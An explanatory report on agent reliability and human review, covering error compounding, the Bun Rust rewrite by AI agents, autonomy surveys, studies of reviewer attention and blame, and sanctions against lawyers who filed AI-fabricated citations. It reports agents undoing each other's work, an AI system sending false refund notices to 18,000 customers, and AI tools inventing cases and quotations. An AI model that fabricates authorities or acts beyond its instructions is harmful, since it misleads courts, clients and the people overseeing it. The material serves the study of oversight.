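Agents work in steps, and a long job gives them many chances to go wrong. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 steps of a job succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it is about 90 per cent.

| Success rate per step | All of 10 steps succeed | All of 100 steps succeed | All of 1,000 steps succeed |
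|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real agents don't fit this model exactly. They sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which improves the true figure. They can also build on a mistake, so that one wrong supplier number early in a job spoils everything after it. The effect of an error also depends on whether the 100 steps form a chain. If the accounts agent makes 100 separate payments at 99 per cent accuracy, the chance that all are right is still 37 per cent, but on average only one is wrong, and it doesn't affect the others. If the agent takes 100 steps to produce one set of annual accounts, a single error may make the whole document unreliable.

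The same arithmetic shows why review can be valuable. If a reviewer checks every step and catches nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncaught error rises from 37 to 90 per cent. But this assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert through all 100 checks, even though 99 of them, on average, will find nothing.

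### A million lines of code in 11 days

Software engineers can often get a computer to do that checking, which has let some of them give agents a great deal of freedom. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the largest such projects. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. It had 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig, and many of its crashes came from mistakes in handling memory. Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate it into Rust.

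In May 2026, agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated the code in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others, which were given the changes but none of the first copy's reasoning, checked it for faults. Sumner, who supervised the agents, spent most of the 11 days reading outputs for signs of trouble. When he found a problem, he usually changed the instructions that produced it and left the agents to redo the code. For example, when the agents began undoing one another's work early on, he banned the commands responsible.

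Sumner could not have read the million lines that the agents added. He relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks and work whatever language Bun is written in. He confirmed that the tests were running, tried the program himself, and then accepted the new version into Bun's main code, a step before releasing it to users. The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and now did not, and the team has fixed them all. In one, a line of code that looked the same in both languages ran in the version developers use for testing but was missing from the version users receive.

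Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so he had reason to want the project to succeed. But the code is public, and the result is hard to dismiss. It is a poor guide to what an agent could do in an office, because Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, had years' worth of automatic tests, and could discard the whole attempt if it failed. The bookkeeping firm has no automatic tests to catch the agent adding a digit to a fish bill.

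### Everyday work at AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do the work their own staff give them, which is messier than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October 2026, the rate at which agents inside the company completed tasks on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring the training of a model to 35 per cent for starting a training run and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

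In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam compares these figures with METR's. Naam finds that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas METR measured four hours for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Without that adjustment, the gap would be wider.

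Part of the gap between 16 minutes and four hours comes from how each organisation counts the time a person needs for a task. METR's human experts are new to each task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems and may need a fraction of the time. As Naam notes, METR's staff knew about this problem, and estimates put the difference at up to tenfold, which would explain most of the gap but not all of it. The shorter figure is probably more useful to a deployer, because its managers will also compare the agent with experienced employees and give it requests that nobody has tidied up first.

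### How much employers allow

Most deployers allow their agents little autonomy. *Humans at the Helm of AI*, which HFS Research produced with the technology firm Altimetrik, draws on a survey of 505 senior executives at very large companies. Only 7 per cent said that AI operated with high autonomy in critical workflows, while 20 per cent reported partial autonomy in selected processes and 19 per cent reported control shared between people and systems. The rest used AI for recommendations or for set tasks under human oversight.

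*The Adaptive Advantage*, an October 2026 survey by the Wharton School and the research firm GBK, found a similar pattern. According to press accounts, 48 per cent of managers let AI act only after a person approves, 35 per cent use it for drafts or suggestions, and 17 per cent let it run while someone monitors it. About five in six therefore leave the decision to act with a person.

People who build agents describe similar limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and found that 68 per cent of the agents in use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, all ten succeed about 90 per cent of the time, which makes ten a sensible place to stop. The survey is a year old, and agents have improved a lot since, so the typical limit may now be higher.

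But what executives report about a company's approval process may differ from what employees do. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic analysed how people use its coding agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The figures are consistent with that interpretation, but they don't show how many errors the agent made while nobody was watching. Even at a company that requires a person to approve every action, many employees may have turned off the approval requests.

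When people do approve an agent's actions, they often see little of how it reached them. In the HFS survey, 53 per cent of executives listed human review among their top three ways of building trust in AI, making it the most common choice. Yet only 18 per cent said that their leaders and teams could clearly see how AI reaches its decisions, and only 26 per cent said that human judgment prevails when a person and the AI disagree. HFS and its partner have an interest in showing that companies need help, and executives may not know what reviewers see. Still, even on a generous reading, many reviewers are in the payments manager's position, able to approve an action but with little to base the decision on.

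### When caution is a mistake

HFS treats the scarcity of autonomous AI as a missed opportunity, and some deployers are probably too cautious. If an agent sorts incoming invoices into folders and a mistake takes seconds to reverse, approving every choice wastes the clerk's time and may use up attention that the payments manager needs for large transfers. Sumner would have made little progress if he had insisted on approving each of the thousands of changes his agents made.

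A capable agent can still do harm quickly, particularly when a person has given it bad instructions. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* repeats two examples from Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees. At an American retailer, an employee made a mistake in the instructions for automating customer emails with AI. In under six hours, the system falsely told more than 18,000 customers that they had a refund or a cancellation. At an electronics company, a faulty prompt put a flagship device on sale at 85 per cent off for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. The details are hard to check because Walter, who has a product to sell, did not name the companies. Either mistake could have happened with a capable model, which might have sent the false emails even faster.

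Limiting the size of the action would have helped in both cases, as it would have with the fish invoice. The retailer could have made the agent pause after 50 emails until someone had read a few. This would have taken very little time and worked however capable the agent was. A deployer can set an agent's autonomy according to how much damage an error could do and how easily someone could undo it, allowing more freedom with the invoice folders than with the bank account.

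Managers disagree about who is responsible when these arrangements fail. In the Wharton survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, about a quarter held the employee using the AI responsible for a serious error, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. Around 10 per cent named the vendor, and about as many were unsure. The low figure for vendors is consistent with the terms of their contracts. But those contracts don't specify who inside the customer's organisation is responsible, so an employee who approves an agent's work may not know whether her employer would hold her, her manager or the risk team responsible for an error she missed.

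## The ALEX-3 experiment and other studies of review and blame

An employee who is unsure which colleague would answer for an agent's error might also blame the agent itself. This is easier if her employer lists the agent as staff on its organisational chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing an agent as an employee changes how carefully managers check its work. Emma Wiles is a professor at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at the BCG Henderson Institute, part of Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

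The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. Thirty-one per cent said that their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23 per cent said that their company lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. Companies that list agents tended to be larger, and 76 per cent of the managers at these companies said that their company also presents AI as a tool. The researchers recruited participants through a commercial network of experts, so the figures may not hold for managers in general.

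### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues illustrate the practice with an invented finance department that resembles the bookkeeping firm. Its AI employee, Heath Ledger, has a job title and gets monthly performance reviews. The AI reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay. It can schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run, but a human manager must sign off before any money is paid out.

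The researchers expected the job title to matter because people check their own work differently from a subordinate's. A manager who finds a mistake in her spreadsheet thinks that she made it. But in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles suggests that if people start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to believe that Steve made the mistake. Blaming a human Steve would serve some purpose, because the company could retrain or dismiss him. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who people feel is responsible and who can be held responsible. One manager told them that when AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

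They also borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to approve a decision, while real authority is effective control over it, which usually belongs to whoever has the information. The payments manager has formal authority over every payment. If she stops opening the invoices, the agent's drafts effectively determine what the firm pays, even though she still approves each payment.

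### Five flawed documents in 20 minutes

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. HR managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budget documents. According to The State of Brand, the errors included a contract that would supposedly reduce costs, although costs rose in the spreadsheet attached to the budget, and an entry-level job that required more than ten years' experience.

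The researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three accounts of where the documents came from. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft them. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's organisational chart. The rest read that a human employee called Alex had written them. The documents were identical, so any systematic difference in the reviews should come from the account.

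Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors she flags. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a perfect review scores 1. A manager cannot score well by flagging everything, which lowers precision, or by flagging only the most obvious error, which lowers recall.

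Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly. Her precision is 8/12, or 0.67, her recall is 8/20, or 0.40, and her F1 is 0.50. If she had flagged a harmless passage instead of one of those 8 errors, her F1 would have been 0.44.

### What the label changed

Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The researchers then looked separately at managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their charts, and found that calling the drafter an AI employee rather than an AI tool changed several outcomes. The right-hand column below shows the AI-tool group's average plus the estimated effect.

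| Managers with AI agents on their company's charts | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors found (recall) | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer, at the risk of a penalty | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility the manager assigned to herself, out of 100 | 51 | 42 |
| Responsibility the manager assigned to the AI, out of 100 | 19 | 27 |

F1 fell by 7 points, or 16 per cent of the AI-tool score. In the invented example, one misplaced flag makes roughly that much difference. Requests for another reviewer rose much more, by 22 points, or 44 per cent. In the earlier survey, managers with agents on their charts were slightly more likely than others to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly.

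Almost every manager asked for another reviewer when it was free, so the researchers also ran a version in which asking could win or lose reward tickets. A manager who asked for help gained three tickets if she had found fewer than half the errors, but lost three if she had found more than half. Wiles interprets the increase as managers passing the problem on, and told HCAMag that they were "kicking it down the road" because they already felt the work was not their job.

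Another interpretation is that the managers knew they had done badly. Most had found fewer than half the errors, so they were usually right to ask for help. The paper's measure of whether managers asked for help when they needed it improved by about 17 points under the AI-employee label. If a second reviewer were as good as the first and caught errors independently, together they would find about 45 per cent of the errors under the AI-employee label and 49 per cent under the AI-tool label. On these assumptions, the extra requests make up for nearly half of the lost accuracy, but the company has to pay for more second reviews.

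The responsibility figures also need careful interpretation. Managers answered "Who do you hold accountable for these documents?" by dividing 100 points among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and "other". A manager who gave ALEX-3 points may have meant that it caused the errors, which is true, rather than that it should answer for them. Even in the group where the label mattered most, managers gave themselves more points than they gave the AI. This differs from the attitude Wiles describes in Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026), in which managers think an AI employee's mistakes are a problem for the technical team or the executives, not for them.

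### How strong is the evidence?

The main weakness is that the subgroup is small. If 23 per cent of the managers whose reviews the researchers could score had agents on their charts, the subgroup had about 160 people, or about 55 for each label. The paper's graphs show 90 per cent confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 per cent ones. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95 per cent interval for the fall in F1 of almost nothing to 13 points. The evidence for an increase in requests for another reviewer is stronger, with an interval of roughly 8 to 36 points.

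Researchers who divide a sample into enough subgroups will eventually find an apparent effect in one of them by chance, so it matters whether they chose the subgroup in advance. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for further review among the main outcomes but does not mention organisational charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers planned this comparison before they saw the results.

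There are still reasons to take the subgroup seriously. The managers answered the question about charts before the experiment, so the label could not have influenced their answers. The researchers had a plausible explanation for the difference: the phrase "AI employee" means little to someone whose company has none. They also divided the managers by how often they used AI, industry and company size, and none of these produced the same pattern. However, at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, the label moved almost 6 points of responsibility from managers to the AI, so organisational charts may not be the whole explanation.

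The accounts differed in more than the label. The AI-tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. The AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months and had done the drafting. Some managers may have checked less because they assumed that six months was long enough for someone to notice a bad employee. But the human Alex had also been on the team for six months, and his label caused no comparable fall in accuracy, so length of service probably does not explain the result by itself.

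BCG advises companies on reorganising work around AI, so it stands to benefit from a finding that companies need to redesign how they supervise AI. The paper clearly reports the null result for the whole sample, but BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of the team's Harvard Business Review article, does not. The summary reports that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, and cites a study of more than 1,200 managers without mentioning the subgroup. The State of Brand repeats the 18 per cent figure, and Fortune (2026) reported that putting agents on organisation charts makes human employees worse at their jobs. The figure may come from a different measure or version of the analysis, since recall alone fell by about 19 per cent in the March paper.

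Other accounts were more careful. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports both the null average result and the subgroup result, as does HCAMag. HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる*, a Japanese report on a later version of the paper, reports a 17 per cent fall. That version describes the same 813 managers, so it is not a replication.

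### Most errors got past everyone

The managers did badly under all three labels, and this matters more than which label they saw. With the AI-tool label, managers across the whole sample found 41 per cent of the errors, and about three in ten of their flags marked something that was not an error. The averages for the other two labels were almost the same. The managers were experienced, regularly reviewed such documents at work, and knew they were being studied.

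The task was hard because the managers had only 20 minutes for five documents, or four minutes each. Managers who ran out of time would have missed every error in the documents they had not reached. The managers also had no colleagues to ask and no real budget at stake. But four minutes is 12 times as long as the payments manager has for each payment. The documents also contained more errors than a reviewer would normally expect, which may have kept the managers alert.

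Recall of 41 per cent greatly reduces the value of review in a long task. In the earlier example of a 100-step job, a reviewer with that recall would raise the chance of an error-free result from 37 per cent to only 55 per cent, while one who catches 90 per cent of errors would raise it to 90 per cent. The bookkeeping firm would probably gain more by giving the payments manager more time or automatically flagging unusual amounts than by changing what it calls the agent. Wiles and colleagues did not vary the time or the tools, so their experiment can't show how large the difference would be.

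### Blame in teams of people and AI

Managers in the ALEX-3 experiment answered questions about documents that had not yet harmed anyone. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, in which people assigned responsibility after something had gone wrong. The studies concerned a bank team that processes loan applications, made up of either two people or one person and an AI system. In the story, an internal investigation found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The story did not indicate which member had caused the mistake.

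Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. In every study, they assigned the person more responsibility when the other member was an AI system, by 7 to about 14 points.

In the first study, participants imagined being on the team. They gave themselves 48 points when paired with AI, slightly less than half the responsibility, and 41 when paired with a colleague. In the second study, participants judged other people. They gave a person about 65 points in a team with AI, compared with 51 to 54 in a team of two people. The difference was similar whether the team had falsified clients' finances or misnumbered some files. In the fourth study, participants assigned less responsibility to themselves than to a stranger called Jo, but the presence of AI raised both figures by 9 or 10 points.

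Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as restricted by its instructions and role, so they assume the human had more freedom to act differently. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5 of the 12 points. The researchers measured autonomy rather than varying it, and participants rated it after assigning responsibility, so some may have rated the human as more autonomous because they had already blamed that person. Two other explanations had less support, because participants paired with AI did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth, and the degree of mind they attributed to the AI did not explain how they divided responsibility.

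The scale may account for part of the result. It had only two ends, so participants could not assign responsibility to the bank or the software vendor. A participant who believed that software cannot be morally responsible would have had to assign all responsibility to the human. In the first study, answers varied much more when the partner was AI, as one would expect if people disagreed about whether an AI system can be responsible at all.

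The researchers did not preregister the studies, and participants read about a bank rather than working in one. Still, the effect appeared in all four studies and is consistent with Elish's observation that people tend to blame the nearest human operator.

### Do the results conflict?

Wiles and colleagues found that some managers moved responsibility from themselves to the AI, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues found that people moved it towards the human. These findings come from different comparisons, so they do not necessarily conflict. The main ALEX-3 result compares an AI employee with an AI tool, while the bank studies compare an AI partner with a human one. The ALEX-3 experiment also had a group with a human employee, so it allows the second comparison too.

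| Extra responsibility for the human, out of 100 | AI employee compared with AI tool | AI employee or partner compared with a human one |
|---|---|---|
| ALEX-3, no agents on company charts | +1 | +4 |
| ALEX-3, agents on company charts | −9 | −6 |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | not tested | +7 to +14 |

At companies without agents on their charts, which were the large majority, managers took about 4 points more responsibility when their subordinate was ALEX-3 than when it was Alex. This difference is in the same direction as the results of the bank studies. At companies with agents on their charts, managers took about 6 points less responsibility when the subordinate was ALEX-3. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out zero difference, so the experiment is compatible with the bank studies but gives them little support.

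The scales also differ. ALEX-3 had its own category but the human Alex did not, so managers who blamed him presumably assigned his share to "my team". The team received 35 points on average under the human label, compared with 21 under the AI-tool label. Managers might therefore have assigned responsibility differently simply because the form listed different options.

If the difference between the two kinds of company is real, perceived autonomy could explain it. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse when an AI system has broad delegated authority or when the humans must follow strict procedures. A place on the organisational chart may signal such authority. Most participants in the bank studies probably had no AI colleagues with job titles, and so pictured the AI as restricted software. Neither team tested this inference. To test it, researchers would have to ask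 managers at both kinds of company how much autonomy they think an agent has, and ideally vary its authority in the experiment.

A simpler possibility is that companies that put agents on their charts differ in other ways. Their managers tend to hold more junior positions, for example, and may be used to someone else having the last word. The researchers randomly assigned the labels but not which companies had agents on their charts, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding an agent to a company's chart would make its managers less careful.

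The two effects could also occur together, in different people. Suppose the bookkeeping firm lists its accounts agent as a member of the finance team. The payments manager might then feel less responsible for its drafts and check them less thoroughly. After the £41,500 payment, her colleagues and the restaurant's owner might think the agent was only following its instructions, and blame her more than they would have if a junior clerk had drafted it. Researchers have not followed the same error from review to blame in this way, though some have asked mock jurors to judge doctors who used AI.

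### When only one option is left

Supervisors may also feel less responsible because the software leaves them little to decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten videos of the drone getting into difficulty, for example in bad weather, and had seven seconds after each to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions. Depending on the group, a support system left six, four, two or one of them available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. Participants could also reject every action.

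In the first nine situations, the support system left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had less influence on the outcome and understood less about it. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. The one-option group made better decisions than the others because the software had already decided correctly for them, but people with two options did no better than people with six.

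These participants felt less responsible, but they did not clearly hold anyone else more responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, and ratings of the AI's differed only between the one-option and six-option groups. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so one party's rating could fall without another's rising. This could not happen in most of the other studies, because their participants had to divide a fixed total. In real organisations, a reviewer might feel less responsible without anyone else feeling more so.

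In the tenth situation, nobody could have prevented the crash, but participants who had several useless options felt more responsible than those who had one, apparently because they seemed to have a choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering supervisors pseudo-choices, which make them feel responsible without letting them prevent harm. The participants were online volunteers, and no real drone crashed. Professional drone supervisors might be better at telling when a choice is real.

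The payments manager can approve or reject a payment. Participants in the drone study could also refuse to act, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because refusing would not have saved the drone. Rejecting a payment is more useful, because the firm can investigate and pay the supplier a day later. But if every rejected payment comes back to her the same afternoon with no further information, and the finance director counts it against her quota, rejecting is not much more useful than refusing was in the drone study.

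Wiles advises companies to name a person who owns each agent and answers for what it does wrong. Wiles and colleagues add that companies should set minimum standards for review and make sure that requests for a second reviewer don't replace careful checking by the first. They cite older research in which people examined information more carefully when they expected others to evaluate their judgment, so naming an owner might improve reviews, but they did not test this. If the bookkeeping firm made the payments manager the agent's owner and kept the twenty-second quota, she would be no better able to catch the next overpayment, though the firm would know whom to discipline for it.

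## Lawyers who file citations invented by AI

The payments manager's firm can decide what her approval means, but a lawyer's employer cannot change the legal meaning of the lawyer's signature on a court document. Since 2023, judges have repeatedly had to decide what should happen when such a document cites cases that an AI system made up. They have now produced a large body of decisions on whether the person who signs AI-generated work is responsible for its errors.

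### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, as far as she can tell after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". If she breaks the rule, the court may sanction whoever was responsible, but only as much as needed to deter similar conduct. It must hold her firm jointly responsible unless the circumstances are exceptional.

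The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's 1989 description of checking a filing as the signer's "personal, nondelegable responsibility". A lawyer may leave the research to a colleague or a machine, but she cannot defend herself by saying she assumed somebody else had checked it. The principle isn't specific to AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a lawyer abdicated the same duty by letting other people file papers under his login.

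However, Rule 11 does not require the signer to guarantee that the document is correct. In January 2026, in *Gharavi v. Google*, a federal court in California declined to sanction a lawyer who had cited a nonexistent criminal case. The lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law, an established research service, and the court found that he had been neither reckless nor dishonest. The decision appears in a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist.

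Professional bodies can also discipline lawyers, under rules that most American states base on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes keeping up with relevant technology. Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court. Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers everyone else who helps, such as paralegals. Both require a firm's managers, and anyone who directly supervises these people, to take reasonable steps to make sure they follow the rules. A supervisor is responsible for another person's violation if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. She can therefore be disciplined for supervising poorly, but she isn't automatically responsible for every mistake a subordinate makes.

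The ABA applied the rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion advises managers to set clear policies on AI and supervisors to make sure staff follow them. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read them all if she has tested the tool on a sample and found its summaries accurate. The ABA is stricter about court filings, for which lawyers must review the AI's citations and analysis and correct any errors, including the omission of a case that controls the outcome. The opinion covers generative AI in general and gives no separate guidance on agents that carry out long research projects by themselves.

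### From one case to more than two thousand

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a lawyer suing an airline did his research with ChatGPT and a colleague signed the brief. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find seven of the cases it cited. When the judge demanded copies, the lawyer had ChatGPT write them. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) points out in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that one invented decision listed a real appeals judge among its authors. The judge in *Mata* imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, so the signer was already being held responsible for research he had not done.

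Charlotin's database contained 2,184 cases by 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so the total tripled in less than ten months.

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use remained unproven. Many of those people were not lawyers; of 50 decisions that Charlotin listed for two weeks in January 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves. The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. It also can't show how often AI makes things up, because nobody counts the AI-assisted filings that were correct. The increase could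 be due to more people using AI, judges looking harder, or both.

### The user, the signer and the head of the practice

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, several lawyers at Butler Snow played different parts in the same mistake while defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. A partner added citations from ChatGPT to two draft motions without checking them, and five were false. The lawyer who had written the drafts reported to this partner. He corrected the grammar of the additions, then signed and filed the motions. He did not know that the partner had used AI, and he did not normally check citations that his superiors added. The head of the practice group, whose name was also in the signature blocks, did not know about the AI either. He had only scanned one motion and had not read the other.

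Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the authorities that license them. She also made them send her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. She did not fine them, because she thought the modest fines in earlier cases had plainly failed to deter anyone.

Manasco assessed each lawyer separately but reached the same result for each. The partner had ignored repeated warnings and his firm's policy on AI. The signer could have discovered the problem with a quick spot check. The head of the practice had neither checked the motions nor asked anyone else to, and his explanation suggested that this was how he usually worked. His attempt to avoid attending the hearing also counted against him.

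She released an associate who had received the drafts by email but not worked on them, and a lawyer whose name the signer had included by mistake. She also released the firm, which had required permission and full accuracy checks for AI research since June 2023. After the error came to light, the firm paid outside lawyers to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 other filings, and they found no more fabrications.

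The firm may have been lucky in the type of document its lawyers filed. Rule 11 does not apply to motions about discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, so Manasco relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers. Using that power requires bad faith or something close to it, and she found none in the firm's own conduct. Under Rule 11, the firm would have shared responsibility unless she found exceptional circumstances. The higher standard makes her ruling on the individual lawyers more striking, because she held that signing without any check was close to bad faith even for those who had no idea AI was involved.

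Other judges have been more lenient with lawyers who played a minor role in a case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for it. In a Wyoming case that Manasco discusses, by contrast, the judge sanctioned lawyers who had let a colleague add their signatures to motions they had never seen.

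### When the firms pay

Two months before *Johnson v. Dunn*, a ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) divided responsibility almost the opposite way. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two law firms represented a woman in a dispute with her insurer. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who copied its research into the brief. He didn't tell them he had used AI, and they didn't ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong.

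The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case. He told the lawyers that he could not find two of the authorities. They removed those two, called the problem an accident, and sent the brief back with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. Wilner considered this perhaps their worst failure, because he had already given them a specific warning.

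Wilner ordered the firms to pay $31,100 between them, mostly to cover his own fees for dealing with the problem, and did not punish any individual lawyer. He called the episode a "collective debacle" and accepted that the apologies were sincere. Making the firms pay is reasonable when the mistake happened in the handover between them, but Wilner did not divide the fault between the lawyer who used the AI and the lawyers who failed to check his work.

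The client owed nothing, but Wilner threw out the brief and refused to order the disclosures she had wanted from the insurer. He acknowledged that she was not at fault and would suffer for her lawyers' mistake. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a much worse outcome for a client in a New York trademark case. The judge entered judgment against the client after its lawyer repeatedly filed false citations, and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59. The lawyer had put one brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself.

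### A solicitor who had been warned

England has no Rule 11, but solicitors remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court judges wrote that a lawyer who relies on research done by AI has the same duty to check it as one who relies on a trainee's work.

Haringey Law Centre, a charity, hired a trainee barrister to argue that the council should provide a homeless man with temporary housing. Her written argument cited five cases that do not exist. The council's solicitor wrote to the law centre twice about them. The barrister then drafted a reply in which she played down the false citations and refused to explain them. The centre's supervising solicitor approved the reply and had a paralegal send it.

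An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. The High Court referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. The barrister denied using AI to write the argument. The judges concluded that either she had deliberately cited fake cases or her denial was untrue, and that either could be contempt of court. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and the people who trained and supervised her might also have been at fault.

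The judges had narrower concerns about the solicitor. He had not known the cases were fake, and his centre did not normally check the citations of the barristers it hired. The judges asked his regulator to look at how he responded to the council's letters and whether he had made sure the barrister was competent to do the work. They cleared the paralegal completely, because she had asked the barrister for the missing cases several times, reported the problem to her supervisor and done what he told her.

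In a second case that the court heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on research by his own client, who had used AI tools. Eighteen of the 45 authorities did not exist, and one fake decision was attributed to the judge who was reading it. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator. It did not refer a barrister who had seen the documents and advised against the application, because he had not put them before the court. The judges also warned the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers that courts would in future ask what they had done to prevent such errors.

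### Real cases, false quotations

The appeal ruling most relevant to AI agents is *United States v. Farris* (2026), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky and three other states. A court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI product that the owner of the legal database Westlaw markets as agentic. CoCounsel drafted a brief, and the lawyer spent six hours adding to it. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

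The brief cited only real cases but included three fake quotations. It also misreported an earlier case as one in which the court had reversed a longer sentence, when the court had upheld that sentence. The judges held that using real cases did not excuse the lawyer. They cited Rule 5.3 and found that he had fallen short by relying on staff, rather than himself or another lawyer, to supervise the AI's work. A lawyer therefore cannot satisfy the duty to supervise an AI tool just by assigning a person to operate it.

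The court removed the lawyer from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the authorities that could discipline him. It credited him for admitting the mistake promptly. It did not name or punish the staff member. The client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

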